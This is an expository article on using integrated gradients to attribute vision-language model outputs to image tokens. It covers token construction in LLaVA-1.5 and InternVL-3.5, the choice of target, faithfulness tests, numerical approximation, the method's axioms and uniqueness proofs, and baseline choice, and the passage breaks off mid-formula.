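# Integrated gradients for image tokens: scoring their contribution to a vision model's output and testing the scores

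## What are image tokens, and what does it mean to attribute an output to them?

Integrated gradients attributes a neural network's output to the parts of its input. It gives each part a positive or negative score, and the scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for an uninformative input, called the baseline. In a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes an answer, image tokens are the convenient parts to score. These are vectors, usually a few hundred per image, each representing one small square of the picture. A high score is supposed to mean that the token contributed a lot to the answer.

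According to *AnswerMap* (2026), a paper on explaining such models, scores like these are useful because a radiologist reading a machine-written report, or an auditor checking a claim, wants to know which part of the image the answer came from. A model can write a fluent sentence about a picture from its knowledge of language alone, and the reader can't tell from the sentence whether it has done so. Token scores are meant to show directly which parts of the image the model used, but the reader still needs to know how the method ranks the tokens and how to test whether the ranking is right.

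### From pixels to tokens

The transformer was first built for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which takes pieces of an image in place of words. It cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into square patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. It flattens each patch into a list of colour values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the patch embedding. It then adds a learned position embedding to each patch embedding, because the network otherwise has no information about where each patch was. One extra vector, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence and belongs to no patch.

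The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step computes, for each token, a set of weights over all the tokens and uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' contents. The second step applies a small network to each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's existing vector. After the last layer, a classification head turns the class token's vector into one number per class. These numbers, called logits, are raw scores of any size and sign, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

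Any patch in a vision transformer can attend to any other, so the top-left patch can affect the bottom-right one in the first layer. Almost the only built-in information about the image's two-dimensional layout comes from how the image is cut into patches, and the network has to learn the rest.

A vision-language model puts such an encoder in front of a language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that is popular for experiments on image tokens, largely because it is simple. Its image encoder is a version of CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images to captions. The encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, the highest resolution available for CLIP, and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 tokens.

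A two-layer network, the projector, then converts each token from the encoder's format to the language model's. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that each token has 1,024 numbers before the projector and 5,120 after it, the length of a word's vector in the larger of the two LLaVA-1.5 models. The 576 converted vectors are the image tokens (many papers say "visual tokens"). They go in front of the question, and the language model, Vicuna, handles them like additional words of context, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. At the last position, Vicuna produces a logit for every entry in its vocabulary, and the entry with the highest logit normally becomes the next piece of the answer.

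In the language model, unlike in the encoder, each position can use information only from earlier positions. The image comes before the question, so the image tokens' vectors are the same whether somebody asks about the dog or the weather. Any processing specific to the question happens at later positions, which use information from the image tokens.

The InternVL-3.5 model family, introduced by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *InternVL3.5*, has the same three parts but produces its image tokens differently. It turns a 448-pixel square into 32 by 32 tokens, or 1,024, then merges each 2 by 2 block into one, leaving 256 tokens that each cover 28 by 28 pixels. It splits larger pictures into several 448-pixel tiles and encodes each separately, along with a thumbnail of the whole picture. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024) used up to 12 tiles in training and up to 40 in testing for an earlier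 model in the family. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used at most six tiles to save computation, which gives up to 1,792 tokens including the thumbnail. A dog in a tiled picture appears in both the thumbnail and at least one tile, so the credit for it can split between them.

### A token is not quite its patch

*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) points out that each image token keeps a spatial correspondence to an original patch, which gives some justification for drawing each token's score over its patch and reading the result as a map of the image. But this correspondence is only positional. By the time a token reaches the language model, the encoder's attention layers have let every patch influence every other, so the token can also contain information from other patches.

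Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-language models*, measured how much an object's tokens depend on its surroundings. They ran each of 2,392 photographed objects through the model twice, once in its full scene and once with everything except the object greyed out. They compared only tokens whose patches lay wholly inside the object, so the underlying pixels were identical. If a token encoded only its own patch, the two versions would have a cosine similarity of 1, meaning that the vectors point the same way. The averages were 0.57 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.68 in InternVL3.5-14B. These figures average over many layers, so they don't show how much of the mixing happens in the encoder, and a flat grey surround is an unusual input. Even so, a good deal of what an object's tokens encode depends on what surrounds the object.

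*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports a more extreme case in large vision transformers. About 2% of the tokens in DINOv2, an image encoder, end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers occur in background areas where a patch looks much like its neighbours. A simple classifier could recover an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. However, a classifier given a single outlier token named the type of aircraft in the picture with 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% for a single ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network discards redundant local content from these tokens and uses them to store information about the whole image. They found similar outliers in OpenCLIP, a close relative of LLaVA's encoder. The cause is still under study; *Vision Transformers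 Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) tests whether feedback from the class token into the patches produces the outliers.

This makes attribution scores harder to interpret. A high score on a patch of empty sky might correctly measure the token's contribution to the output but wrongly suggest that the sky itself mattered.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained classifiers to read each token's grid position at every layer of LLaVA-1.5. Position was readable early in the encoder and largely lost by its final layers, then became readable again inside the language model, peaking around layer 12 in the 7-billion-parameter version. This loss probably harms heatmaps less than it suggests, because content can stay local even where a classifier cannot recover the coordinates. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues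 (2024) decoded image tokens inside the language model as though they were about to become words. Across 170 images with large objects, an average of 23.7% of the positions on the object decoded to the object's own name. Picking the best layer for each image raised that figure, but an exact match from a vocabulary of tens of thousands is a strict test. A token's score is therefore only roughly a score for a place in the picture, which matters when interpreting a heatmap that looks strange.

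### Which number to explain

An attribution method explains one number at a time, called the target output, which the user must choose. Neo and colleagues ask the model "Is there a [o] in the image?", where [o] is the object's name, and explain the logit of "Yes". *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) explains the logit of the model's top-ranked token.

Let $F$ be the target output and $e_i$ the vector of image token $i$. The gradient $\partial F/\partial e_i$ has one entry for each number in $e_i$, giving the rate at which $F$ would change if that number rose very slightly. These rates hold only near the current input. An attribution score, by contrast, is a single number per token, in the same units as $F$, for the share of $F$ that the method assigns to that token. A negative score means the method counts the token as having lowered $F$. Integrated gradients computes these scores by adding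 up gradients along a path from the baseline to the real input.

Small differences in the target matter more than one might expect. Take a yes/no question. *AnswerMap* turns the two logits into a probability:

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{\exp z_{\text{yes}}}{\exp z_{\text{yes}} + \exp z_{\text{no}}}$$

If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Yes" is $1/(1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})})$, which depends only on the difference between the two logits. Suppose the logits are 9 and 7, so that the probability of "Yes" is about 0.88. If an image patch raises both logits by 3, to 12 and 10, the probability stays the same. A token can therefore get a large score for the "Yes" logit without affecting whether the model answers "Yes" or "No". An explanation of why the model said "Yes" and not "No" should explain the difference between the logits.

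The gap widens when the task changes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked the same models to list the objects in a photograph, where the target is the logit of the correct class, and to "Please provide the bounding box coordinates of the {class}", where the target is the coordinates, written as text over several output tokens. They then shuffled all the image tokens before they entered the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on boxes fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while accuracy on naming objects rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. Naming an object seems to require the right tokens in any order, while drawing a box also depends on their positions. A ranking of image tokens that explains the class may therefore not explain the box, even when the object, photograph and image tokens are the same.

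### Looking right and being right

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing it is to a person, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either one without the other, though people tend to conflate them.

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a dinner table with a fork on it and asked whether there is a fork. It answers "Yes", and the heatmap highlights only the fork. When the fork is painted over with tablecloth, the model still answers "Yes", because the plates and glasses are enough. The fork may have contributed something to the first answer, but the answer did not depend on it, so the heatmap was misleading. A faithful heatmap would have put weight on the plates, though most people would have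 thought that was a mistake.

This happens often. Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased objects from photographs, filled in the background, and asked their three models "Is there a {class} in the image?". The models wrongly detected the missing object in 56% to 70% of cases. When the prompt asked for a list of objects instead, the rate fell to between 27% and 45%. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes a model that reports an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, alongside a heatmap that highlights the outline of the heart. The paper also cites a figure of 99.1% for how often one chest X-ray model, LLaVA-RAD, gives the same answer from the text alone. The image has almost no effect on the answers of a model like that, so it hardly matters where the heatmap lands, even though most viewers would find a heatmap on the heart reassuring.

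Looking at a heatmap cannot establish whether it is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. They also exclude human-made labels, because a good explanation of a wrong answer should point to whatever produced that answer. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents a heatmap method for vision-language models, similarly argues that scoring heatmaps by their overlap with human attention can penalise a map for correctly following a model's hallucination. Likewise, agreement with a human-drawn outline of an object is evidence that a ranking is plausible, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if one already knows that the model relied on the object.

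The alternative is to change the input and see how the model responds. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a testable claim about which parts of the input matter. One test erases the highest-ranked parts to see whether the decision changes, and another keeps only those parts to see whether it stays the same. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so every such test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method to fail somewhere if the standard is perfection. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or single input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

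## How does integrated gradients compute a score for each token?

The obvious way to score a token is by its gradient, since a token that matters ought to affect the output when it changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this fails with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

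ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. So $f$ rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only $x$ changed, so it should get all the credit. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0 and $x$ gets no credit. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common fix, doesn't help, because 2 times 0 is 0.

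The same thing can happen in a large model. If the model assigns a very high probability to there being a dog in a photograph, slightly changing one of the dog's tokens may hardly change the output, even though the output depends on the dog.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients gets round this by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. Write $E$ for the image tokens together, $E'$ for their baseline values, and $e_{ij}$ for the $j$-th number in token $i$. The path is the straight line

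$$E(\alpha) = E' + \alpha (E - E')$$

with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0.3$, every number in every token has moved 30% of the way from its baseline value to its real one. The score for a single number is

$$A_{ij} = (e_{ij} - e'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(E(\alpha))}{\partial e_{ij}} \, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the number has moved. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The distance is 2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the change in the output.

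If the question's word vectors stay fixed, $F(E')$ is the output for the same question with an uninformative image. The word vectors can also move along the path, so that the words get scores too. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* did this to compare how much the models relied on the text and on the picture.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(E(\alpha))$ be the output at each point of the path. Each number changes at the constant rate $e_{ij} - e'_{ij}$, so by the chain rule

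$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial F(E(\alpha))}{\partial e_{ij}} (e_{ij} - e'_{ij})$$

The integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 is $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(E) - F(E')$. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the scores, so

$$\sum_i \sum_j A_{ij} = F(E) - F(E')$$

If the logit of "Yes" is 9 with the real image and 4 with the baseline, the scores add up to 5. The scores can be read as shares of the output only when the baseline's output is close to zero.

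This derivation needs $F$ to be reasonably smooth. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that $F$ be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so its gradients add up to 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit and which have a gradient at almost every point of the path. Ordinary components can break the condition about the path. For example, $\max(x, y)$ has no gradient anywhere on the line $x = y$, and the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along that line. This is unlikely to be a problem for LLaVA's image tokens, because its language model uses a smooth function where older networks have ReLU.

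### Replacing the integral with a sum

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a large network, so software measures the gradient at $m$ points along the path and averages. Sundararajan and colleagues use evenly spaced points:

$$A_{ij} \approx (e_{ij} - e'_{ij}) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(E' + \frac{k}{m}(E - E')\right)}{\partial e_{ij}}$$

With 5 steps, the one-input example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 0.8, compared with the true value of 1. With 50 steps, 24 points fall below 1 and the 25th lands on the kink, where the gradient is undefined. Counting that gradient as 0 gives a score of 24/50 times 2, or 0.96.

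Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking that the scores approximately add up to $F(E) - F(E')$ and using more steps if they don't. For the toy function, 20 steps give only 0.9, so it needs more.

The placement of the points also affects the result. If the 50 points had been in the middle of their intervals, the answer would have been exactly 1. Captum is a widely used attribution library, and its *Integrated Gradients* page lists 50 steps and the Gauss–Legendre rule as the defaults. This rule uses unevenly spaced and weighted points and is very accurate for smooth functions. Captum returns the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, only if the user requests it.

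The number of steps needed varies widely between models. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model, 4 steps recovered 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature. For language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The gap levelled off at about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but was more erratic for Qwen, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used only 8 steps for its vision-language models, so small differences between its scores could easily be numerical error.

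*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, found in an experiment with 100 synthetic features that the gap roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. A simple sum usually behaves this way, though more sophisticated rules can shrink the gap faster on smooth functions.

The completeness check can miss errors in individual scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral for the total. The gap doesn't show how errors are spread over the individual scores, and these errors can cancel. For example, if $F = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$, with the same $f$ as before and both inputs going from 0 to 2, the true scores are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8. Both scores are 20% off, but the check passes because they add up to 0, exactly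 the change in $F$.

So the scores themselves are worth checking too. *GNN-VIEW* correlates the scores from $m$ steps with those from $2m$. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, sets a limit on the completeness gap. It also requires a median rank correlation of at least 0.95 between token rankings from repeated calculations with different sample counts and random seeds. It describes these thresholds as practical choices that may not suit other studies.

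Another option is to make the scores add up by construction. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a prediction among a transformer's layers, credits each step with the actual change in output across it, so the total is exact for any number of steps. This is convenient for layers because each layer's credit is a single total. But dividing a step's change among 576 image tokens would still require a rule for each token's share, and an exact total would not be evidence that the rule was good.

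### From thousands of numbers to one score per token

Each image token in the larger LLaVA-1.5 model contains 5,120 numbers, so one picture yields nearly three million scores. The standard way to get one score per token is to add up the signed scores of its numbers:

$$A_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$$

This keeps completeness because it only groups terms of the same sum. One can group further, for instance by adding up the scores of all object tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues grouped scores for a chemistry model, where bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction for one molecule and all other pairs contributed −3%.

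Adding signed values also lets them cancel. Here are three imaginary tokens with two numbers each:

| Token | Score of first number | Score of second number | Signed sum | Size of the sum | Length (L2 norm) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| C | −3 | −1 | −4 | 4 | 3.2 |

The last column gives the length of the vector formed by the two scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squares and is never negative. B ranks first by signed sum, C by the absolute value of the sum, and A by length.

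A's two numbers have large effects in opposite directions. If the model is linear, meaning that each number adds a fixed amount per unit to the output, returning A to its baseline changes nothing, and a score of 0 is right. (Real models aren't linear, which is one reason why a correct score need not predict what happens when somebody removes the token.)

C lowers the target output, so it falls at the bottom of a ranking by signed score, which is useful for finding the tokens that supported the answer. It moves to the top in a ranking by absolute score, which is useful for finding the tokens that affected the answer in either direction. The difference matters in a removal test because tokens with opposite signs can offset each other. In the linear case, removing B lowers the output by 3, removing C raises it by 4, and removing both raises it by only 1.

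The sign of a score can be informative, and ranking scores by absolute value hides it. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them, and concluded that the network was using the boundaries.

Studies of text also distinguish signed from absolute scores. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on detecting dementia from language, averages both the signed scores and their absolute values over all of a word's occurrences. The signed average indicates whether the word tends to support a dementia prediction, and the absolute average measures how strong its effect is in either direction. A word that supports the prediction in half the cases and opposes it in the rest could have a signed average near 0 and a large absolute one. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked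 Language Models* (2023) treats signed and absolute integrated gradients as separate importance measures. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* adds up the signed values within each token and then takes absolute values, which suits a comparison of how much the text and the image matter but loses the direction of the effect.

A good reason to keep the signs within a token is that the signed sum stays the same when the axes are rotated, whereas the length can change. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post defending integrated gradients, points out that the vectors inside a network have no obvious natural axes, so a sensible score shouldn't depend on which axes one uses. Suppose token A's two numbers are both 1, its baseline is 0, and the gradients are 5 and −5. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees so that one points along the token, the token becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and the gradient $(0,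 7.1)$. Multiplying them number by number gives 0 and 0, so the length falls from 7.1 to 0, while the signed sum is 0 both before and after the rotation.

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compared the L2 norm with the mean over a word vector's numbers, which ranks words in the same order as the signed sum. When the researchers erased the top-ranked words, those chosen by the L2 norm were more influential for most attribution methods, including integrated gradients. When they kept only the top-ranked words, neither score was consistently better. The models handled text in several languages, so the result may not carry over to image tokens, but it is a reason to doubt that the signed sum, though neater in theory, always gives the more useful ranking.

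### The procedure and its cost

The whole calculation is short. In the following pseudocode, `E` holds the image tokens, `E0` their baseline values and `F` the target output:

```
total = zeros with the same shape as E
for k = 1 to m:
    point = E0 + (k / m) * (E - E0)
    total = total + gradient of F at point

parts = (E - E0) * total / m         # one score per number
score[i] = sum of parts[i, j] over j # one score per token

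gap = sum of all scores - (F(E) - F(E0))
```

Each step takes a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients for all the numbers in all the tokens at once. With 50 steps, an image needs 50 passes of each kind, plus a forward pass at the baseline for the completeness check. The steps don't depend on each other, so a graphics card with enough memory can process several together.

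A more direct method is to ablate the tokens one at a time and record the change in the output. For a LLaVA image, this takes 576 forward passes, plus one with no token ablated. Each step of integrated gradients runs a forward pass and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as one or two forward passes. Fifty steps are therefore equivalent to 100 to 150 forward passes, about a fifth of the compute that ablation needs. Integrated gradients needs more memory, however, because the backward pass uses intermediate results that a forward pass alone can discard.

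This advantage depends on the number of steps. The two methods take equal compute somewhere between about 190 and 290 steps, and at the 500 steps that *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* used for Llama, ablating every LLaVA token would take less. Integrated gradients compares better on a picture that InternVL-3.5 splits into 1,792 tokens, because ablation would need 1,792 passes and the number of integrated-gradients steps needn't grow. Readers of the post by Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion about connections inside a network, that ablation takes less compute to measure one connection but integrated gradients can take less to measure many.

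Integrated gradients also takes more compute as the number of target outputs grows, because each target needs a separate backward pass at every step. An ablated run, by contrast, produces the logits of every possible answer.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose this formula by starting from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method ought to have, and looking for a method that had them. They did not choose it by experimental performance because, they report, every experimental test they could think of could not separate three possible sources of error: unnatural altered inputs, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. In the table, a "feature" is any single number in the input.

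| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. |
| Sensitivity (b) | If the output never depends on a feature, that feature gets a score of 0. |
| Implementation invariance | If two networks give the same output for every possible input, they get the same scores. |
| Linearity | The scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$. |
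| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. |

The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a), as the opening example shows. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older methods that pass credit backwards through a network, also fail it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards too, satisfy sensitivity (a) but fail implementation invariance. Their rules follow the individual operations inside the network, so implementing the same function with different operations can change the scores.

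Because integrated gradients is linear, for a yes/no question the scores for the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits are the "Yes" scores minus the "No" scores. This doesn't extend to the probability of "Yes", because the softmax function isn't linear.

For image tokens, implementation invariance guarantees equal scores only when two models compute the same function from the tokens to the output. Two complete models could give identical answers to every photograph and still have different encoders, which would produce different tokens and possibly different scores. Symmetry also rarely applies to image tokens. It requires that swapping two tokens leave the output exactly unchanged for every possible input, which is unlikely because the language model also receives information about each token's position.

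Not everyone wants all of these properties. One reader of Apollo Research's post doubted that completeness was worth having and thought no sensible method could provide it. Another replied that scores with no fixed total hardly count as attributions. Their disagreement is partly about what the scores are for. Completeness matters for dividing up an output, such as comparing the image's share with the question's, but it matters much less for only finding which tokens to look at.

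### Is it the only method that satisfies them?

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that it was, in a sense, and made the argument in two parts. They first widened the field to path methods, which add up gradients along any path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input:

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i} \, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is a single feature and $\gamma_i$ is its value along the path. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims that path methods are the only ones that satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness, citing a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman on how to share the cost of a joint project. It also claims that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry.

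Lerma and Lucas illustrate the role of symmetry with the function $F = x_1 x_2$, where both features go from 0 to 1. If the path is drawn in a square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The scores add up to 1 for any path, as completeness requires. A straight diagonal path gives each feature 1/2, but a path that curves below the diagonal gives $x_1$ a lower score than $x_2$, even though swapping the two features leaves $F$ unchanged.

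Even in 2017 the claim had an exception, because averaging over several paths also satisfies the axioms. The Shapley–Shubik method does this by switching the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the changes. Its scores can differ sharply from those of integrated gradients. Suppose $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley–Shubik gives each of them 1/2, because whichever feature switches last takes the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". They object to Shapley–Shubik mainly because it takes so much computation, since even one ordering requires as many runs of the network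 as there are features.

Both parts of the uniqueness claim are wrong as stated. The symmetry axiom applies when two features share the same baseline value and the same input value. Lerma and Lucas found paths that are straight in those cases and curved otherwise, so the paths satisfy the axiom without being straight lines. They admit that such paths are artificial and see no reason to use them in practice.

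The other error is more serious. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that Friedman's theorem relies on assumptions that make sense for costs but fail for neural networks. It assumes that the total cost never falls when demand rises and that no one's share is negative, but a network's output can fall as a feature increases, and attribution scores can be negative. Without those assumptions, the theorem doesn't rule out paths that double back.

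For $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (0.5, 1), such a path could raise $x_1$ to 1, then raise $x_2$ to 1, then lower $x_1$ to 0.5. The first step leaves the output at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0. The second raises the output to 1, so $x_2$ gets a score of 1. The third lowers the output to 0.5, so $x_1$ gets −0.5. The scores correctly add up to 0.5, but $x_1$ has a negative score even though raising either feature never lowers the output.

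Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules this out. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if no feature ever lowers the output on its way from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never double back. The result extends to ReLU networks under some technical conditions. Integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik both belong to this family.

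*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) proves that each of four sets of stronger conditions singles out integrated gradients. In the table, a "baseline attribution method" is any rule that takes an input, a baseline and a function and returns one score per feature.

| Methods under consideration | Conditions that only integrated gradients meets |
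|---|---|
| Methods using a single path that never doubles back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Baseline attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Baseline attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |
| Baseline attribution methods for very smooth (analytic) functions | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

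Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change its score. This is a reasonable requirement for image tokens, whose numbers have no units. It also rules out Lerma and Lucas's curved paths, because it requires the path to have the same shape for every input and baseline.

Proportionality is harder to justify. It requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is 0. This is fair when investors put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for a machine-learning model.

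Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change in a feature. If one function is always at least as steep in one feature as a second function is in another, the first feature's score per unit must be at least as high as the second's. The version for networks with ReLU needs either a slightly different definition of steepness or non-decreasing positivity as an extra axiom.

Integrated gradients divides credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For $F = x_1^{100} x_2$, with both features rising from 0 to 2, it gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the change in $F$ and $x_2$ 1/101. The Shapley value, the average that Shapley–Shubik computes, gives each of them half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the uneven split fairer, since $x_1$ enters the product a hundred times. But $F$ is 0 if either feature is 0, so someone who wanted to know what would happen without $x_2$ might prefer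 the even split.

Apollo Research's post gives another argument for uniqueness. It requires that if the axes are rotated so that one points along the vector, that axis gets all the credit, and it argues that only the straight line meets this requirement. The argument relies on Friedman's theorem in its original form, so it needs the same correction.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) object that each characterisation "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". They are right about the class, because every proof starts from a fixed set of methods and shows that only one meets the conditions. Their point about the path applies only to the first row of the table, and only in part, because that proof assumes a single path but not a straight one. In the other three rows, the straight path follows from the conditions. Those proofs instead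 assume that the conditions are desirable, so somebody who rejects proportionality has no reason to accept the conclusion that depends on it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is unlikely to be a single best attribution method, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. They present their axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is suitable. All four proofs take the baseline as given.

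## Which baseline and which path suit image tokens?

Every integrated-gradients score is a comparison with the baseline. Suppose we show a model a photograph of a dog and ask whether there is a dog in it, and the logit of "Yes" is 2 higher than the logit of "No". If "Yes" is 6 lower than "No" for a black image, the scores for this difference in logits add up to 8 and account for the whole change from a strong "No" to a "Yes". For a blurred copy of the photograph, "Yes" might already be 1 higher, so the scores against that baseline would add up to 1 and account only for what the fine detail contributed. A token could rank first with one baseline and near the bottom with the other without either set of scores being wrong.

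Sundararajan and colleagues compare using a baseline to assigning blame, which always involves some idea of what would have happened otherwise. They recommend a baseline whose output is near zero and which contains no signal. The second condition matters because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that a network's score for "elephant" is zero. With that image as the baseline, the attribution scores for a photograph of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

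The near-zero condition is harder to meet in a vision-language model, which also receives the question and can answer it confidently even when the image is black. For a yes/no question, a neutral baseline gives "Yes" and "No" about equal logits. The black image in the example isn't neutral, so checking the baseline's output is worthwhile before interpreting the scores as reasons for a "Yes".

### The black-pixel problem

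A black image is the traditional baseline for pixels. Its main weakness follows from the first factor in the formula. For a pixel with value $x$ and baseline value $x'$,

$$A = (x - x') \times (\text{average gradient along the path})$$

A black pixel scores 0 against a black baseline, however large the gradient is, because both values are 0. For example, a network with a single pixel $x$ as input and the output $F = 1 - x$ gives 1 for black and 0 for white. Its output depends only on that pixel, yet a black pixel scores $(0 - 0) \times (-1) = 0$ against a black baseline. Against a white baseline it scores $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$, which credits the pixel with the whole output. Completeness holds in both cases, because each score equals the difference between the output for the black pixel and the output at the baseline, which is $1 - 1 = 0$ for black and $1 - 0 = 1$ for white.

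Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe a killer whale whose black parts don't show up in the heatmap. They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction, even though that level would be fatal.

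Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline. This is appropriate when a match means that a feature is missing, but a black baseline can also make the method overlook black objects. A white or green baseline causes the same problem for white or green objects. The affected colour may also not be the one the user expects. Many image encoders, including CLIP, subtract an average colour from every pixel before processing the image, so a baseline of zeros after that step is a greyish image, not a black one.

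### Other images as baselines

Averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline seems to fix the problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the average gradients along the two paths are $g_b$ and $g_w$, the averaged score is

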